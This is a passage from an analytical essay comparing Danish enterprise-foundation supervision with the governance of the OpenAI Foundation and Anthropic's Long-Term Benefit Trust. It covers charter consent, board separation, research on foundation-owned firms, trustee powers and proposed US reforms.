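Philea's *Legal Environment for Philanthropy in Europe* (2024) explains that these "enterprise foundations" have their own law, separate from the one for ordinary foundations. The official text, Retsinformation's *Bekendtgørelse af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde*, requires the founder to give up the assets irrevocably for one or more purposes, which don't have to be charitable. The state supervises a foundation even if it exists to keep a company independent or to support the founder's descendants. An American attorney general's special authority,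 by contrast, depends on the purpose being charitable.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Laws Governing Foundations in Denmark*, an older page, lists two supervising agencies. Denmark has since given the job to one, the Danish Business Authority, whose officials are civil servants and don't run for election. The agency can do several things that an American attorney general usually can't do without a judge:

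- It decides whether a foundation may change its charter, including its purpose.
- It can refuse consent to an extraordinary transaction that would endanger the foundation or make its charter impossible to follow.
- It can remove a director for serious misconduct or clear unfitness.
- It can tell the board to give away more or less if its grants are badly out of proportion to its means, and it can cut directors' pay.

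The agency checks whether a board is obeying the law and the charter, but it doesn't decide which scientists should get grants or which drugs Novo Nordisk should develop.

Carlsberg shows how charter approval works. For most of its history, the Carlsberg Foundation had to own at least 51 percent of the brewer's shares, which made it hard for the company to raise money by selling new ones. In 2007, with official approval, the foundation changed its charter so that it needed only a quarter of the shares but still a majority of the votes. The next year, Carlsberg issued new shares to help pay for its part of Scottish & Newcastle, a large British brewer. In 2025, OpenAI similarly wanted to raise money freely while its foundation kept control.

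If the OpenAI Foundation were Danish and its charter required it to control the PBC, the foundation would need the agency's consent to give up its Class N shares. The attorneys general of Delaware and California would get 21 days' notice and would have to sue to block the deal. The Danish rule gives a supervisor time to study the deal, and a board that disagreed with a refusal would have to challenge the decision.

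A 2026 Danish bill, *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde*, proposed lifting some requirements on enterprise foundations.

### Keeping the two boards apart

Denmark relies mostly on recommendations from a national committee to separate a foundation's board from its company's board. Moalem Weitemeyer's *New Recommendations On Foundation Governance* (2025) reported the committee's latest adjustments. The committee has advised that a foundation's directors should not also sit on the board of a company the foundation controls, unless that company is a wholly owned holding company. It has recommended at least three independent members for a foundation board of nine to eleven people.

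A foundation need not follow this advice, but it must declare in its annual report or on its website whether it does, according to *Recommendations on Professional Foundations Management*, a guide by the law firm HjulmandKaptain. If a foundation departs from a recommendation without good reason, the agency may question the board. The agency may order the board to comply only if it has separate legal grounds.

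The two best-known foundations have departed from the advice on separate boards. Flemming Besenbacher chaired both the Carlsberg Foundation and the brewer for much of the 2010s. In October 2025, Novo Nordisk's chair and six other directors said they would leave after disagreeing with the Novo Nordisk Foundation about how quickly to change the company's board. Shareholders then elected the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, to chair the company, and the foundation had enough votes to decide the election.

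The Novo Nordisk case shows that a foundation can use its control forcefully. The foundation replaced directors because the company was losing ground to a competitor in weight-loss drugs. The OpenAI Foundation might instead have to replace directors because the company was succeeding too fast to be safe.

### What Hansmann and Thomsen found

Henry Hansmann, a law professor at Yale, and Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, have studied why foundation-owned companies do well without ordinary owners. In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), they find it striking that boards that appoint their own members have long had complete control of so many successful companies. The usual theory, in which shareholders keep managers honest, predicts that such companies will do badly.

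An earlier version of Hansmann and Thomsen's research covered 121 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. They measured "managerial distance", or how separate the foundation is from the company it owns. An important part of the measure is whether different people sit on the two boards. Companies with more distance performed better financially. Their explanation is that foundation directors who don't also run the company can judge it more objectively, much as an outside owner would.

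Thomsen and Rose (2004), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, found that foundation-owned Danish companies did no worse than the rest of the market on stock returns or market value from 1996 to 1999. In later work with other colleagues, Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies borrow less, survive longer and replace their managers less often. The lower turnover of managers could mean that foundations are patient, or that they are slow to dismiss bad managers.

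The results from Germany are less favorable. *Foundation Owned Firms in Germany* matched foundation-owned companies with similar family firms and found that the foundation-owned companies' financial performance was somewhat weak.

### How much of this supervision can explain

Supervision probably explains little of the difference in performance that Hansmann and Thomsen found, because all 121 companies belonged to foundations under Danish supervision. Good performance may also have come before the separation of the boards, since a large and successful company can more easily recruit separate directors for each board.

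The good record of Danish foundations as a whole is also hard to attribute to supervision. German states supervise foundations too, with weaker results. Founders tend to leave successful companies to foundations, which makes foundation ownership look better than it is. Researchers can't measure the effect of supervision because there are no similar unsupervised Danish foundations for comparison.

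These studies didn't measure whether boards keep to the founder's purpose, which is where the agency's consent rules are more likely to help. Thomsen notes that these foundations typically put the business goal ahead of philanthropy, so healthy profits usually show that they are doing their job. Profits show very little about whether a foundation meant to keep AI safe is doing its job.

The finding about distance is still useful for AI developers because it suggests that outsiders judge a company better than the people who run it do. OpenAI would probably score badly on Hansmann and Thomsen's measure because its boards overlap.

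### Anthropic's trust is not a charity

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, like OpenAI's operating company, but no charity controls it. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. They hold a special class of stock, Class T, that lets them elect and remove some of its directors. By October 2026, this power covered four of the seven board seats.

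Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which pursues a purpose rather than benefiting named people. Anthropic's outside lawyers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), say in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that they designed it under section 3556 of title 12 of the Delaware Code, the state's law on noncharitable purpose trusts. Courts traditionally refused to recognize most noncharitable purpose trusts because they had neither beneficiaries nor an attorney general to enforce them. Delaware's statute solves this problem by letting others enforce them.

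Anthropic's trust agreement gives the right to enforce the trust to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of its shares for long enough. Neither Anthropic's account of the trust nor its lawyers' article mentions an attorney general.

Delaware's attorney general could argue that the trust is charitable, since Anthropic's mission is to develop AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". That argument looks weak because a charitable trust may serve only charitable purposes, and Anthropic's trustees must also consider stockholders' financial interests. The trust also has almost no property to protect, since its Class T stock has no economic rights, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). No court appears to have considered the question.

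The attorney general keeps the powers that apply to any Delaware corporation, and any state can use its consumer-protection laws. But those powers cover Anthropic's conduct, not whether the trustees are doing their job.

Attorneys general might have more to do with Anthropic's new Public Benefit Fund. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the fund received 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent of the company. These would be worth about $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that Anthropic expected in October. If the fund is a charity, a state could check how it spends the money. But its shares, which Anthropic confusingly also calls Class N, have almost no voting rights, so the fund couldn't influence the company.

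### Who can change or overrule the trust

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to change the trust's powers:

- The trustees and the stockholders can agree on a change.
- The trustees and the company's directors can agree on one, but only until the trust gains the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A large enough supermajority of stockholders can make a change without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority grows over time.

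Critics worried early on that investors could remove Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Anthropic called the provision a "failsafe" and said it was needed because the trust was an experiment. That is a fair reason for a new structure to be flexible, but a body meant to restrain investors is less useful if they can remove it.

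*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a blog post that examined the company's charter shortly before the share offering, found no way in it for other stockholders to override the trust. The override provision must therefore be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time. Two weeks later, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a translated Wall Street Journal report, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed.

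The offering gave Anthropic's founders more power. A company they jointly own holds a single Class F share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, including the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose. Public investors share the other 49.9 percent, so they could probably never form a supermajority without the founders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the founders can, with their employees' agreement, get rid of the trust that is supposed to check them.

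The Class F share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders still at the company. The Class T share has no end date, so the trust could become more powerful as the founders leave.

The trust has also been slow to use its power to appoint directors. When loops wrote in October, one of the trust's four board seats had been empty since May. That left its directors with three of the six filled seats, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, normally breaks ties. The trustees could have restored their majority at any time by filling the seat.

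### Compared with OpenAI's Foundation

The main differences look like this:

| | Danish enterprise foundation | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a charity? | Not necessarily | Yes | No |
| Who chooses its members? | Its charter decides | Its current directors | Its current trustees, after consulting Anthropic |
| What is its stake in the company worth? | Often billions of dollars | About $190 billion in March 2026 | Nothing |
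| Which company directors does it choose? | Those its votes can elect | All of them | A majority |
| Can it halt a product itself? | Not normally | Yes, through its safety committee | No |
| Who can take action if it neglects its purpose? | The Danish Business Authority | The attorneys general | The company and some stockholders |
| Whose consent does it need to give up control? | The agency's, if this endangers its purpose | Nobody's, but it must give notice | Stockholders' |

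The trustees have no financial stake, which is an advantage over OpenAI's arrangement because holding back a profitable model would not shrink their own endowment. They also don't sit on Anthropic's board. But trustees can still hope for a job at the company. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. In September, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, one of the trust's first five members, to its board.

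OpenAI's Foundation has stronger powers than Anthropic's trust. If managers wanted to release a model that the foundation or trust considered dangerous, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could halt the release. Anthropic's trustees could demand information, give advice and replace directors, but they would have to rely on the new directors to stop it. Bilanz reports that the trust can block important decisions, whereas Anthropic's own account mentions only a right to advance notice of some of them. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, under the IPO filing, the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management.

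If the outside body ignores the danger, the attorney general of Delaware or California could subpoena the Foundation's records and sue its directors for neglecting the mission. At Anthropic, either a group of stockholders would have to object to a release that might make them money, or the company would have to sue the people who chose most of its board. Stockholders are more likely to sue trustees for being too cautious than for not being cautious enough.

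Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 made it easier for stockholders to sue its directors over the company's public purpose, as a listing would at OpenAI. But this right to sue doesn't extend to the trustees.

### Which other AI developers answer to an attorney general

Few other AI developers are charities. The best known is the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started in 2014. It builds language models and publishes them along with their training data. EleutherAI, a smaller research group that releases open models, is also a nonprofit.

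Supervising Ai2 should be simpler than supervising OpenAI, because the charity does the work itself and has no investors. Washington's attorney general can question the board that makes the decisions, without going through a foundation's shares in a company. The hardest case would be a deal like OpenAI's in 2019, in which Ai2 moved its staff and models into a for-profit business. The state would then have to ask what the charity got in return.

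No charity controls Google, Meta or SpaceX, which owns xAI, so among the developers of the most capable models, only OpenAI answers to attorneys general in their role as supervisors of charities. That role gives them no say over how most of the industry governs itself.

### What the United States could copy from Denmark

Separate boards would be the easiest Danish feature to copy by agreement. The OpenAI Foundation could promise that most of its directors would serve only on its own board, and publish its reasons if they did not. Given how Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk have behaved, a binding promise would be better than a recommendation.

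The consent rule would do more to protect the Foundation's control. California's legislature could extend its consent rule for hospital sales to any charity giving up control of a large company, and a statute would be harder to weaken than an agreement. OpenAI has little reason to accept a consent rule voluntarily now that its restructuring is complete, so California's best chance of getting one by agreement may be in settling its lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack.

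States should be more careful about copying the power over grants. The OpenAI Foundation's planned grants are small relative to its wealth, so an official who could order it to spend more might do a lot of good. But that official would also face pressure to keep the money in the state. A law could reduce that pressure by giving the official power over only the total amount and leaving the choice of recipients to the Foundation.

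An outside body could also help choose the directors. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters elects the Carlsberg Foundation's board from among its own members, and OpenAI could let a scientific academy fill a few seats on its Foundation's board. But as the Bishop Estate's history shows, outside selection only works if the people choosing are independent.

Anthropic would need a different reform, because its trust isn't a charity. Delaware could follow Denmark and supervise any foundation or trust that controls a large company, whatever its purpose. The European Law Institute's *European Enterprise Foundations Model Law* offers a starting point, with draft articles on board independence, checks on legality and official approval of charter changes. Delaware may not want to, since it earns a lot of money from companies that could incorporate elsewhere. Anthropic could act sooner by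 amending the trust agreement to let an independent person or organization enforce it.

None of this would give the supervisor any expertise in AI. The Danish Business Authority has never had to judge whether Novo Nordisk's drugs are safe, because medicines regulators check that before patients can buy them. The United States has no agency that approves AI models before release. A Danish-style supervisor could protect the Foundation's power to stop a dangerous release, but without such an agency it would struggle to tell whether the Foundation should have used that power.
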